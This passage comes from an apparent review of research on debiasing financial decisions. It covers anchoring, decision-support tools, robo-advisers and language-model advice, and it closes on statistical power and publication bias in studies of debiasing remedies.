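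Researchers can't use the formula to settle individual cases, because they have to infer γ from choices that may depend on the frame. The formula also leaves out future wages. A young worker with a secure salary can take more risk than her savings alone would justify, which is a good reason to move towards bonds as retirement approaches.

A practical test could instead check what people understand and whether they stand by their decisions:

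1. Show savers the possible final balances, the chance of ending up with less than they need, and the falls they could face along the way.
2. Ask them to estimate those chances and losses, and correct any misunderstandings.
3. Let them choose a portfolio, then show them the same facts over a different horizon and let them revise it.
4. Follow them for several years, including at least one bad one, to see whether they keep to the plan and still endorse it.

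The display has helped if savers understand the risks better, choose much the same portfolio whichever time horizon they see, and still think later that they chose well. A higher share in stocks would not be evidence either way.

The last step is important because a display that encourages risk may not prepare people for losses. Suppose two savers have $100,000 each, and one puts 90% in stocks after seeing a thirty-year chart while the other puts in 50%. If stocks fall by 40% and the rest of their money keeps its value, they have $64,000 and $80,000. If the bolder saver panics and sells, she will still have about $64,000 when stocks return to their old level, while the cautious one, who kept her stocks, will be back at $100,000. An experiment that ended on the day they chose their portfolios would have counted the bolder saver's choice as the better one.

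## Tools that supply an estimate: valuation software, AI advice and robo-advisers

As well as showing facts, some software estimates what a share is worth or recommends how an investor should divide her savings. This might counteract anchoring by giving her a second number to compare with the asking price or last year's forecast. But the second number may also be wrong, and she may find it no easier to judge than the first.

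### Two accounts of anchoring

Even an arbitrary number can act as an anchor. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, describes an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then what the percentage was. People who saw 10 guessed 25%, and people who saw 65 guessed 45%.

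One explanation is insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move towards a plausible answer and stop as soon as they reach one. Suppose a buyer thinks a used car is worth between €6,000 and €9,000. If the seller asks for €12,000, she adjusts down to about €9,000, and if the seller asks for €4,000, she adjusts up to about €6,000. The anchor can shift her estimate by up to €3,000, the width of the range she finds plausible.

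The other explanation, selective accessibility, is that people test whether the anchor could be the right answer, which brings to mind facts that fit it. A buyer who wonders whether the car could be worth €12,000 notices its low mileage and new tyres. She may reject €12,000 as absurd, but she still has these features in mind when she makes her own estimate.

Both explanations may be right. *Reducing Property Appraisal Bias with Decision Support Systems* (Evans, Lausberg and Sui Sang How, 2019) cites Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich's view that people adjust from anchors they come up with themselves, such as the price of a neighbour's smaller house, but that anchors from other people work through selective accessibility.

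On either account, a warning alone should do little. If the buyer stopped adjusting too soon, a warning may persuade her to go further, but it doesn't tell her where in the range the true value lies. If the anchor brought one-sided facts to mind, she can ignore the asking price and still be misled, because the car's low mileage is real and seems like a reason she thought of herself. Outside evidence, such as recent sales of similar cars, could help in both cases. It might narrow her range from €3,000 to €1,000, or remind her of reasons for a lower price.

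The order of the information may matter too. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 289 people made eight estimates, each with an anchor and some background information. Those who read the background first moved 68% of the way from the anchor to the true value on average, compared with 51% for those who saw the anchor first. The paper reports an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, although its averages imply nearly 0.8. A car website could show the mileage and sales of similar cars before the price, but this won't help buyers who first sort the cars by price.

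### Software for valuing property

George, Duffy and Ahuja (2000), in *Countering the anchoring and adjustment bias with decision support systems*, built a program to help people value property. It displayed warnings alongside the asking price, which was the anchor. The program did not reduce the asking price's influence on people's valuations, and the researchers suspected that the program's design was at fault. Their experiment followed one from 1987 by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, in which both property experts and amateurs anchored.

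Tools that supply content have done better in some experiments. Van Bruggen, Smidts and Wierenga (1998), in *Improving Decision Making by Means of a Marketing Decision Support System*, found that people made better marketing decisions with a system that helped them identify the important variables. Users of the system also varied their decisions more as the market changed, which suggests that they were less inclined to make small changes to their previous decisions.

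How much software reduces anchoring seems to depend on the type of anchor. Haag, Stingl and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Anchoring Bias*, describe a 2019 experiment by Ni, Arnott and Gao in which software for analysing business data reduced the effect of an irrelevant number but not of one related to the task. This is discouraging for investors, whose anchors are usually relevant. A share's price last year or an analyst's forecast is some evidence of its value, so an investor can't simply ignore it.

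Evans and colleagues review two property experiments that had better results than George and colleagues' did. In 2014, Alan Tidwell and Paul Gallimore gave some participants a database that made it easier to look up similar property sales, so they considered more of them. The database seemed to weaken the influence of an earlier expert's valuation. In 2017, Carsten Lausberg and Anja Dust compared standard valuation software with two other versions. One added only a warning about anchoring and a slider for changing the final figure, and its results were unconvincing. The other guided people through the whole valuation, and their figures were more accurate and less spread out.

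Evans and colleagues adapted the guided version for South Africa. They asked 42 professional valuers and 46 students to value an imaginary office building in Cape Town, and mentioned a pending sale at 11 million rand. Of the 88 participants, 47 used a basic spreadsheet. The other 41 had charts of comparable rents, a form for rating the quality of each source of data, and checks for implausible entries. On a final screen, they read an explanation of anchoring and could revise their valuation.

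| | Basic spreadsheet | Decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Average valuation | R13.91 million | R13.37 million |
| Lowest to highest | R9.82–21.57 million | R9.41–18.90 million |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average | 15.6% | 14.8% |

The valuations were slightly less spread out with decision support, but the difference was far from significant (p = .885). Spread is also a poor measure of anchoring, because there would have been none if every participant had copied the figure of 11 million rand.

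The average valuations don't suggest that decision support reduced anchoring either. The anchor was low, so weakening it should have raised the valuations, but people with decision support gave slightly lower ones. That difference could easily be chance, and the experiment had no group that valued the building without seeing an anchor.

The final screen worked no better. Sixteen people changed their valuation after reading about anchoring, and nine of them moved it *towards* the 11 million rand. Evans and colleagues suggest the message confused them.

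### A verdict on the asking price

Haag and colleagues tested a more direct kind of help. They showed people six real advertisements from a German car website and asked what each car was worth. They trained a machine-learning model on about 34,000 listings and treated its predictions as the fair prices. On other listings, its predictions were off by 10% on average.

They ran two experiments with 390 people in total. In the first, 260 people saw the asking prices, and half of the cars appeared with an unrelated advertisement for a €60,000 garage. In the second, 130 people saw no asking prices, but half of the cars again came with the garage. Some participants had no help, while others had one or both of these tools:

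- **Verdict:** a traffic light showed green if the asking price was within 10% of the model's prediction, yellow if it was within 20%, and red otherwise.
- **Explanation:** a chart showed how much each feature of the car raised or lowered the model's prediction, but gave no verdict on the asking price.

The second experiment tested only the explanation, since there was no asking price to judge.

Both anchors had small effects. The garage raised estimates by about €1,000 (0.125 standard deviations) and the asking price by about €1,500 (0.197 standard deviations). When people saw an asking price, the garage made no further difference. The effect of the asking price is less certain because it comes from comparing two experiments whose participants signed up through different websites.

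Both anchors probably brought people's estimates closer to the cars' true values. The model's average prediction for the six cars was about €14,000. People who saw neither anchor gave an average estimate of only €9,400, and those who saw the asking price gave €10,900. Haag and colleagues also report that estimates were generally more accurate in the experiment with asking prices. An asking price is a bad guide when the seller asks too much, but it still helps someone who doesn't know what cars cost.

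The next table shows how the tools changed the distance between people's estimates and the asking price, compared with no tool. The figures combine the coefficients that Haag and colleagues published.

| Tool | Fair price (green) | Moderate price (yellow) | Unfair price (red) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | €1,917 closer | €1,510 closer | €459 further |
| Explanation | €714 closer | €318 closer | €1,011 closer |
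| Both | €2,659 closer | €1,467 closer | €114 further |

Haag and colleagues conclude that the verdict reduced harmful anchoring, with or without the explanation, and that the explanation alone did not. They base this on a significant difference, about €2,400, between the verdict's effect on unfair prices and its effect on fair ones. This difference shows that the verdict helped people treat fair and unfair prices differently, which is useful to a buyer.

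However, nearly all of the difference came from greater trust in fair prices. When the price was unfair, people with the verdict gave estimates only €459 further from it than people with no tool. The standard error is about €830, so the experiment provides no real evidence that unfair prices influenced estimates less when people saw the verdict.

The design of the traffic light may explain this. One Corsa had an asking price of €7,500. A green light would have meant that the model's prediction was between about €6,800 and €8,300, so a buyer could safely answer €7,500. The light was red, which meant only that the prediction was probably below €6,250. The actual prediction was €5,193, and showing that figure would have given people something to adjust towards.

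None of the tools significantly improved accuracy when people could see the asking price. The average error fell by €325 with the verdict, €345 with the explanation and €475 with both. Without asking prices, the explanation reduced the error by €664, which was close to significant (p = .059). These figures may overstate the tools' benefit, because the researchers measured errors against the same model's predictions, so someone who followed the model where it was wrong would still have counted as accurate.

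### When the tool is right and when it is wrong

A tool can improve a decision without improving the judgement of the person who makes it. Suppose a share is worth $50, but an investor anchors on the $80 at which she remembers it once trading and estimates $60. She then sees a program's estimate and moves halfway towards it.

| Program's estimate | Her final estimate | Error before | Error after |
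|---|---|---|---|
| $50 (accurate) | $55 | $10 | $5 |
| $90 (much too high) | $75 | $10 | $25 |
| $20 (much too low) | $40 | $10 | $10 |

In the first case, her estimate improves although she has learned nothing about valuing shares. If she values a similar share tomorrow without the program, she will probably make the same mistake.

The second and third cases show that the direction of the program's error matters as well as its size. The estimate of $20 is $30 too low but does no harm, because it offsets her error. The estimate of $90 is only slightly less accurate, at $40 too high, yet it more than doubles her error. An anchored investor is therefore worst served by a tool that has the same anchor. For example, a program that relies on analysts' forecasts may be too optimistic about the same shares as she is.

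If the program is always either accurate or $40 too high, following it helps on average only if it is accurate more than 75% of the time. This threshold is the same however much weight she gives the program, because more weight increases the benefit and the harm in proportion. She could do better by giving it more weight when it is right, but only if she can tell when that is.

It is realistic to expect people to move about halfway towards a tool's estimate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, people moved 51% of the way to the AI's estimate on average. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2022), in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, cite research in which people moved only 30 to 35% of the way towards advice from other people. In their own experiments, participants rated the credit of companies before and after seeing AI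 advice. Participants were more likely to change their first rating when the advice was further from it, but that rating remained a strong anchor. An investor's own opinion can also be an anchor that a good tool has to overcome.

People may also struggle to tell a good tool from a mediocre one. In an earlier experiment, van Bruggen, Smidts and Wierenga asked 120 students to manage two brands in a simulated market (*The impact of the quality of a marketing decision support system*, 1996). Some had a program that forecast the results of their plans, with an average error of either 3% or 23%.

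| Program | Average market share |
|---|---|
| None | 18.4% |
| 23% forecast error | 20.9% |
| 3% forecast error | 23.8% |

Students who used the more accurate program got clearly better results, but they were no more confident in their decisions than the other students and did not rate their program as significantly more useful. Under time pressure, students tended to rate the less accurate program higher. Each student saw only one program and so could not compare the two, but investors who use one broker's valuation tool are in the same position.

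A researcher could test whether a tool improves people's own judgement by removing it and setting a new task, as Balla did after giving people feedback. Neither Haag and colleagues nor Evans and colleagues did this. Improving people's own judgement may not matter if the tool, like a calculator, is accurate and always available. It matters more for investors who lose the tool when they change brokers, or who need to notice when it has made an absurd mistake.

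### Why following advice need not be anchoring

Some researchers describe reliance on a wrong AI prediction as anchoring bias, but Collins argues that this label is often mistaken. He discusses a 2022 paper by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted, with an AI's help, whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate, which was true in the practice rounds. In the main task of the first experiment, the researchers reversed some of the AI's predictions, which cut its accuracy to 58%.

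Workers who followed the AI were behaving sensibly, given what they had been told. Suppose a worker is right 65% of the time on her own, passes and fails are equally common, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. If they disagree, one of them must be right:

- AI right and worker wrong: 0.85 × 0.35 ≈ 0.30
- AI wrong and worker right: 0.15 × 0.65 ≈ 0.10

The AI is therefore right in about three quarters of their disagreements, and she should follow it. With the AI's real accuracy of 58%, it would be right in only 43% of them, and she should trust her own judgement. She makes a mistake because she believes what the researchers told her about the AI's accuracy, which isn't a bias.

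In a second experiment, workers with AI help did worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong, which Rastogi and colleagues took as evidence of anchoring. Collins points out that the aided workers also did better when the AI was right. To avoid all the harm, they would have had to ignore the AI in exactly the cases where it was wrong.

Collins thinks people more often give AI too little weight than too much. He cites a 2018 experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who could change ten of an algorithm's forecasts made them less accurate on average. He also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. But that result doesn't show whether people trust AI too little or too much, because either could produce it.

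The best weight depends on how accurate the tool is. If the person's errors and the tool's errors are independent and average zero, the most accurate combination gives the tool a weight of

*w* = (person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (tool's typical error)²]

The table illustrates this for an investor whose own estimates are typically off by 20%, using the two error rates from van Bruggen and colleagues' programs.

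| Tool's typical error | Best weight on the tool | Her error with the best weight | Her error if she moves halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 98% | 3.0% | 10.1% |
| 23% | 43% | 15.1% | 15.2% |

Moving halfway is almost ideal with the mediocre tool but wastes most of the benefit of the good one. A person who always moves halfway is making a mistake, but it isn't simply too much or too little anchoring. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, cite recent evidence of this pattern, in which the weight people gave an algorithm depended only weakly on how informative it was. Software could help by showing its past accuracy beside each estimate, if possible for similar cases.

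This argument doesn't justify every response to a number. The €60,000 garage was irrelevant to the value of an Opel Corsa, so it shouldn't have raised people's estimates.

### Robo-advisers and the people who choose them

A robo-adviser is a program that recommends a portfolio or manages one for the investor. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied investors who adopted a program that recommended how to divide their money between shares. After adopting it, the investors showed a weaker disposition effect and were less inclined to chase trends, though neither bias disappeared. Those who had held only a few different shares also became better diversified.

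Investors chose whether to adopt the program, and those who did already had larger accounts, traded more and earned better risk-adjusted returns than those who did not. Comparing the same investors before and after adoption controls for lasting differences like these, but not for the timing of their decision. An investor may sign up because she has just resolved to take her savings more seriously, or because she has had an unusually bad year, and in either case she might have improved without the program.

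Some of the reduction in bias may also come from the program rather than the investor. If the program recommends trades without considering what she paid for each share, she will show a smaller disposition effect by accepting them. Her judgement has improved only if she also stops selling winners too early in trades she chooses herself.

Choi and colleagues summarise two other studies of robo-advisers. Rossi and Utkus (2024) found that robo-advice improved diversification and risk-adjusted performance, especially for people who were poorly diversified beforehand. Bianchi and Brière (2026) found that introducing robo-advice into employee savings plans made people pay more attention to their investments but also trade more, which can harm those who already trade too much. Choi and colleagues also cite evidence that the investors who might benefit most from advice are often the least likely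 to get it or follow it, so a voluntary robo-adviser may help its users without reaching the people who most need help.

### Advice from language models

Choi and colleagues assigned AI advice at random to avoid self-selection. They asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide an imaginary balance between eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each person then saw one of two recommended portfolios and could revise their choice. Two OpenAI models had produced the portfolios from the same information, but one portfolio was much more aggressive than the other.

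About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in people's final portfolios. Overall, 81% of people revised their choice. Of those, 95% moved in the recommended direction, and they went about halfway on average. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference.

People who saw the aggressive recommendation took more risk and could expect higher returns, but their return per unit of risk did not differ detectably from that of people who saw the cautious one. The experiment shows that a company's choice of model can affect how much risk its customers take, even if most of them don't follow the advice completely. It doesn't show whether AI advice is better than none, because everyone received some.

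*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) reports a laboratory study in which personalised advice from a language model improved investors' decisions only when the model had correctly identified their preferences. When the model misidentified their preferences, it steered them towards unsuitable investments, and they did not reliably recognise the advice as bad. The adviser's manner also affected how much investors trusted it, and could lead them to trust a worse adviser more than a better one.

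A language model can also pass on a bias from the user's own question. An investor who has read that a fund failed to beat the market in three of the last ten years will probably use the same words when she asks for advice. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested whether such wording changes the advice models give. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, and asked seven models for a recommendation of "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Each question gave either the chance of success, such as 60%, or the matching chance of failure, 40%.

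The models' recommendations changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 22% for the most consistent model to 63% for the least. Nearly all of these changes were between "uncertain" and a definite answer. Most often, a model answered "uncertain" when the question mentioned success and "no" when it mentioned failure. Answers switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of cases. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, so the exact figures may be out of date.

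In a follow-up test, restating the probability in a standard form before asking for advice cut the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%. An advice service could do this automatically, so the user would not have to notice the frame or remember a warning about it.

Zhang and colleagues tested models rather than their users, but the effect on users is easy to sketch. If someone gives the model's rating a weight of *w* and her own rating the rest, her framing gap becomes

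G(final) = (1 − *w*) × G(user) + *w* × G(model)

Suppose the investors who rated the fund 20 points higher after the positive description move halfway to the model's rating. If the wording doesn't affect the model's rating, their gap falls to 10 points. If the model rates the fund 8 points higher after the positive description, their gap falls to 14. If the model's gap is 30 points, theirs grows to 25, and they may feel more certain because the advice seems to come from an independent source.

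A model that is somewhat sensitive to wording can therefore still reduce its users' bias if its framing gap is smaller than theirs, but we don't yet know how often it is. The 32.4% figure counts every change to or from "uncertain", so it isn't comparable with the gap of 22 to 26 points in experiments on people. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (Jacomuzzi, Alioto and Magni, 2026) examined ten reviews of bias in people's use of AI and found little synthesis of experiments on remedies. Only one of the ten focused on economic decisions. A direct test would give each person one description of a fund, let half of them consult a language model in their own words, and compare the framing gaps in the two groups' final choices.

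## How far the published successes can be trusted

Researchers report success in most published attempts to debias people. Dharanikota and colleagues searched six databases for experiments on technological remedies, such as software and checklists, and found 80 articles describing tests of 100 remedies. The experimenters reported that 80 remedies worked, 14 did not, and 6 worked only in some conditions or on some biases.

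Results in medicine look similar. Ludolph and Schulz (2018), in *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making*, reviewed 87 studies and found that 60 of the remedies (69%) were at least partly successful. The 69% includes partial successes. In an earlier version of the review, *Debiasing Medical Judgments and Decision-Making*, Ludolph and Schulz (2016) counted 27 complete successes and 17 partial ones among 67 experiments, so the success rate was 40% without the partial successes and 66% with them. Ludolph and Schulz's findings don't independently confirm those of Dharanikota and colleagues, because about a third of the articles Dharanikota and colleagues reviewed were about healthcare and some probably appear in both reviews.

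### What counts as a success

Dharanikota and colleagues counted a remedy as effective if one group's answers were significantly less biased than another's, so a small improvement counted the same as a large one. The studies had between 27 and 4,101 participants. Suppose the smallest and the largest each compared two equal groups on a 100-point scale, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points. A difference between the groups would have to be about 20 points to be significant in the smallest study, but only about 1.5 points in the largest.

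The rule also favours studies with many measures. If researchers test a useless remedy on five independent measures, they have about a 12% chance of finding a significant improvement on at least one.

The failures are just as hard to interpret. Two of the 14 ineffective remedies made bias significantly worse. The other 12 showed no significant difference, but some of them may have worked in studies too small to detect the effect. Dharanikota and colleagues did not average the effects in a meta-analysis because the studies differed so much, so their review does not estimate how much bias a typical remedy removes.

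The review covers only peer-reviewed experiments in English, published before September 2023, that explicitly set out to reduce a bias, and it excludes attempts to change the person, such as training. Its seven framing studies include Bhandari and colleagues' but not Cheng and Wu's, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to warnings.

Fasolo and colleagues included warnings, training and feedback. Of the 100 studies they reviewed, 32 tested such remedies, 62 tested changes to the environment and 6 combined the two. They left out decision support systems, which they thought many organisations would find hard to adopt, and studies in which the best choice depended on personal preferences. None of the studies compared the two approaches directly, and comparing success rates across studies doesn't show which approach works better, because researchers tend to use different remedies on different biases.

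### Students in laboratories

Twenty-eight of Dharanikota and colleagues' 80 articles used only students, and another 5 included some. Dharanikota and colleagues write that a majority of the studies involved students, but the share is 41% by their own figures. Only 13 articles recruited people who make the relevant decisions in real life, such as doctors or crime scene investigators. All but two of the studies took place in laboratories or other controlled settings.

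Student samples are not a serious problem for showing that framing effects exist, since Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among physicians. They are a bigger problem for measuring remedies, because the results can overstate or understate the benefit. Students are used to following written instructions, which should make prompts and warnings work better on them. But the older people in Thomas and Millar's experiments had larger framing gaps than the younger ones and seemed to benefit more from doing arithmetic, so a study of students alone would have understated the benefit.

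The setting probably matters more. Someone in an experiment has agreed to read the screen and has nothing else to do, whereas a customer may be checking her account on a train. Remedies that need attention should therefore lose more of their effect outside the laboratory than those that don't, yet researchers have tested them there less often. In Fasolo and colleagues' review, 5 of the 32 studies of warnings, training and feedback were field experiments, compared with 22 of the 62 studies that changed the environment.

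The studies in the first group were also much smaller, with an average of 232 participants against 2,254. Most of them probably had fewer than 232, because the standard deviation was 263, which suggests that a few large studies raised the average.

### How many people a test needs

Small samples are a particular problem for debiasing, because it takes about sixteen times as many people to show that a remedy halves a framing gap as to show that the gap exists. A short derivation gives the number for any other remedy. Suppose *N* people take part in a framing experiment, half with each description, and individual answers have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the framing gap is

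√(σ² / (*N*/2) + σ² / (*N*/2)) = 2σ / √*N*

To test a remedy, the researcher divides *M* people into four groups. The debiasing effect depends on all four averages, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ² / (*M*/4)) = 4σ / √*M*

If the remedy removes a fraction *r* of the gap *G*, the debiasing effect is *rG*. For the researcher to have the same chance of detecting it as of detecting the original gap, the two effects must be the same number of standard errors from zero:

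*rG* / (4σ / √*M*) = *G* / (2σ / √*N*), which gives *M* = 4*N* / *r*²

A remedy that removes the whole gap (*r* = 1) therefore needs 4*N* people rather than 16*N*. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, derives the same fourfold rule from the fact that the second experiment has twice as many groups and needs twice as many people in each.

The next table applies the formula to two typical framing gaps, the average of 22 percentage points for problems like the Asian disease problem and the average effect of 0.82 standard deviations on attitudes to food. The figures are the total sample sizes, rounded, needed for an 80% chance of a significant result.

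| What the researcher wants to show | Formula | Choices | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framing gap exists | *N* | 150 | 50 |
| The remedy removes it | 4*N* | 600 | 190 |
| The remedy removes 70% of it | 8*N* | 1,250 | 380 |
| The remedy halves it | 16*N* | 2,500 | 750 |
| The remedy removes it for one kind of person and does nothing for another | 16*N* | 2,500 | 750 |

The last row covers claims like Cheng and Wu's about involvement. Comparing two remedies that both work is even harder. If one removes half the gap and the other three quarters, they differ by a quarter of the gap, and detecting that difference takes 64*N* people, or about 10,000 for choices. This may be one reason direct comparisons are so rare.

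Many framing experiments have 100 to 200 participants. The next table shows the chance that a study of this size would detect a real improvement.

| Measure | Participants | Remedy removes the gap | Remedy halves the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 100 | 20% | 8% |
| Choices | 200 | 35% | 12% |
| Attitudes | 100 | 54% | 17% |
| Attitudes | 200 | 83% | 31% |

So a study of 200 people has a good chance of detecting a remedy that eliminates a framing effect on attitudes, but it will usually miss one that only halves the effect. If the study measures choices instead, it will usually miss even a remedy that eliminates the effect.

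Some designs need fewer people. One is to have each person make many choices, as Thomas and Millar did, which reduces the noise in each person's average. Another is to compare each person's answers before and after a remedy, though this still needs a control group. By the same formula, detecting the effect of a warning that completely reverses a framing gap (*r* = 2) takes only *N* people, so overcorrection this large is much easier to detect than a modest improvement.

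### Why small studies exaggerate

Significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the effect, so reaching significance with few participants is not a sign that an effect is especially strong. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers an experiment with just enough people to detect a main effect 80% of the time. If the researcher uses the same number of people to look for an interaction half as large, the chance of detecting it is about 10%. The estimates that reach significance are, on average, more than three times the true size.

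The same numbers apply to a warning that truly halves a framing gap, from 20 points to 10. If 100 teams each run an experiment of this size, about 10 will find a significant improvement, and their estimates will average about 34 points, which is more than the whole gap. Anyone who reads only those 10 studies will conclude that the warning eliminates or even reverses the framing effect.

When studies have little chance of detecting real improvements, a larger share of their significant results will also be false. Suppose 20 of 100 proposed remedies work and 80 do nothing. If researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, they will find 16 of the 20 that work, and about 2 useless remedies will appear to help by luck. If their chance is only 12%, they will find just 2 or 3 of the 20, but about 2 useless remedies will still appear to help.

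Replication studies suggest that this problem is real. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) describes an analysis of 131 attempts to repeat published findings in psychology and economics. The attempts succeeded for 48 of the 90 findings that did not involve an interaction, but for only 8 of the 41 that did. These were not tests of debiasing in particular, and Schweizer and Köppel stress that an interaction is more likely to replicate when it has strong theory and earlier evidence behind it. But a claim that a remedy shrinks a framing gap is a claim about an interaction, and testing it usually requires a large sample.

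Researchers can also improve their chances of a significant result by trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked, which is called *p*-hacking. Data Colada gives the example of a result that becomes significant only once the researcher splits the participants by their fathers' age. Debiasing studies give researchers many ways to do this, because participants can be split by numeracy, involvement or experience, and a remedy that fails overall may seem to work in one subgroup.

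### The studies that nobody publishes

Publication bias occurs when the chance of publishing a study depends on its result. If journals prefer successes, or researchers don't write up failures, the average published effect will be too high even if every study was done honestly.

The 80% success rate is suspiciously high. If the studies had all been framing experiments with 200 people or fewer, most should have failed to reach significance even if every remedy had halved the bias. This argument has limits, because some of the studies had thousands of participants, and comparing the accuracy of just two groups takes fewer people than a framing experiment does. Dharanikota and colleagues acknowledge that publication bias may have affected their results, and they could not collect everyone's unpublished data.

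The best evidence on how much difference publication bias makes comes from research on nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave people free to choose any option. In a meta-analysis of more than 400 nudge effects, Mertens and colleagues (2022) found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They combined models of how strongly journals favour significant results with models of how reported effects grow as studies get less precise, a typical sign that unsuccessful studies are missing.

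| Nudges | Average effect before correction | After correction | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Those that change information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Those that change the structure of the choice | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.43 |
| Those about finance | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |

The overall result is less negative than the paper's title suggests, because the data fitted a nonzero average effect about as well as an average of zero. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11, with weak evidence that it differed from zero. The results for information and finance are more worrying for anyone who designs screens for investors, because in both cases the data favoured an average of zero by a factor of more than 30.

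Some nudges can still work when the average effect is zero, and Maier and colleagues found signs that effects varied in every category except finance. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections to the same data and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They emphasise that effects vary widely and that little is known about when nudges work, though they make an exception for defaults, the options people get if they do nothing.

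A later analysis, *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (2025), looks only at the 261 nudge results that were significant at the 5% level. Of these, 202 pass a stricter test, designed so that no more than about a tenth of the results that pass are false. Many published nudges therefore seem to have some effect. This is compatible with a low average effect, because a real effect can be much smaller than the published estimate.

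*Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) concludes that *p*-hacking may have made the nudge literature more accurate. It estimates that the average published effect would have been 0.96 with selective publication alone, compared with 0.53 when *p*-hacking is present too. This could happen if researchers push modest results just over the threshold for statistical significance and publish them, when otherwise only the luckiest and largest estimates would have appeared. Researchers still disagree about the size of the correction, but all these results are consistent with published effects being too large on average.

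### Comparing journals with government trials

Statistical corrections depend on assumptions about which studies are missing. A more direct approach is to examine a complete set of trials. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers all the trials run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. These were 126 randomised trials on 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised take-up of whatever the agency was promoting by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

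DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the difference. That is roughly 5 of the 7.3 points, so without selection the academic average would have been closer to 3.6 points. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges themselves.

Even the government figure may be a little high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* that researchers can report selectively within a trial even when every trial is listed, for example by emphasising whichever outcome looked best. Models that allowed for such selection fitted the data better, although the advantage was smaller with a more flexible model. Maier and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. They also compared 32 of one unit's plans with its final reports. Nearly all the reports gave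 the planned main outcome or disclosed a change, but 28 of the plans did not specify a sample size, so researchers could have stopped collecting data once the result looked good.

Nudges mostly aim to change behaviour rather than to correct judgement, as debiasing does, so we can't use these figures to work out how much to shrink a debiasing effect. But small samples and a preference for significant findings inflated the nudge results. Debiasing research also has many small samples and probably the same preference, so its published effects are very likely too large as well.

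### Field trials, lasting effects and replications

Researchers have rarely tested debiasing software on people making their own decisions. Dharanikota and colleagues' review includes two exceptions, one on decision support in primary care and the other on ideological bias in groups. Ludolph and Schulz also describe moving to real-life settings as one of the field's main challenges.

There is a little more field evidence on investors, but it is not very encouraging. The new display at Frydman and Wang's brokerage made the disposition effect worse, and the investors in D'Acunto and colleagues' study chose whether to adopt the robo-adviser. Beshears and colleagues' year-long experiment has the strongest design of the three, and its displays did not significantly change how much risk people took.

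There is also little evidence on whether the effects last. Fasolo and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Morewedge and colleagues in which a computer game that combined training with feedback reduced several biases for up to three months. None of the studies Fasolo and colleagues reviewed tested whether changes to the environment keep working in organisations. A brokerage can show a warning every day for years, so customers don't have to remember it, but they may stop noticing it, as computer users do with security warnings. Trials should therefore measure a warning's effect the fiftieth time people see it as well as the first.

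Dharanikota and colleagues did not record which studies were preregistered, so we can't check whether those studies had a lower success rate. The best preregistered evidence on investors is probably Weiss-Cohen and colleagues' test of two disclaimers, the SEC's and Newall and Parker's social one. Newall worked on both papers, so a replication by an unconnected team would be more convincing. The reviews' searches ended in 2022 and 2023, so they missed any newer trials.

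Online brokers could run much better tests, because they can vary what customers see at almost no cost. If wording shifts a real decision by 5 percentage points instead of 22, and customers split about evenly between the two options, a test would need around 50,000 people to show that a remedy halves the gap. A large broker could manage that, and the result would be far more credible if the firm published its plan beforehand and committed to reporting its findings even if the remedy failed.
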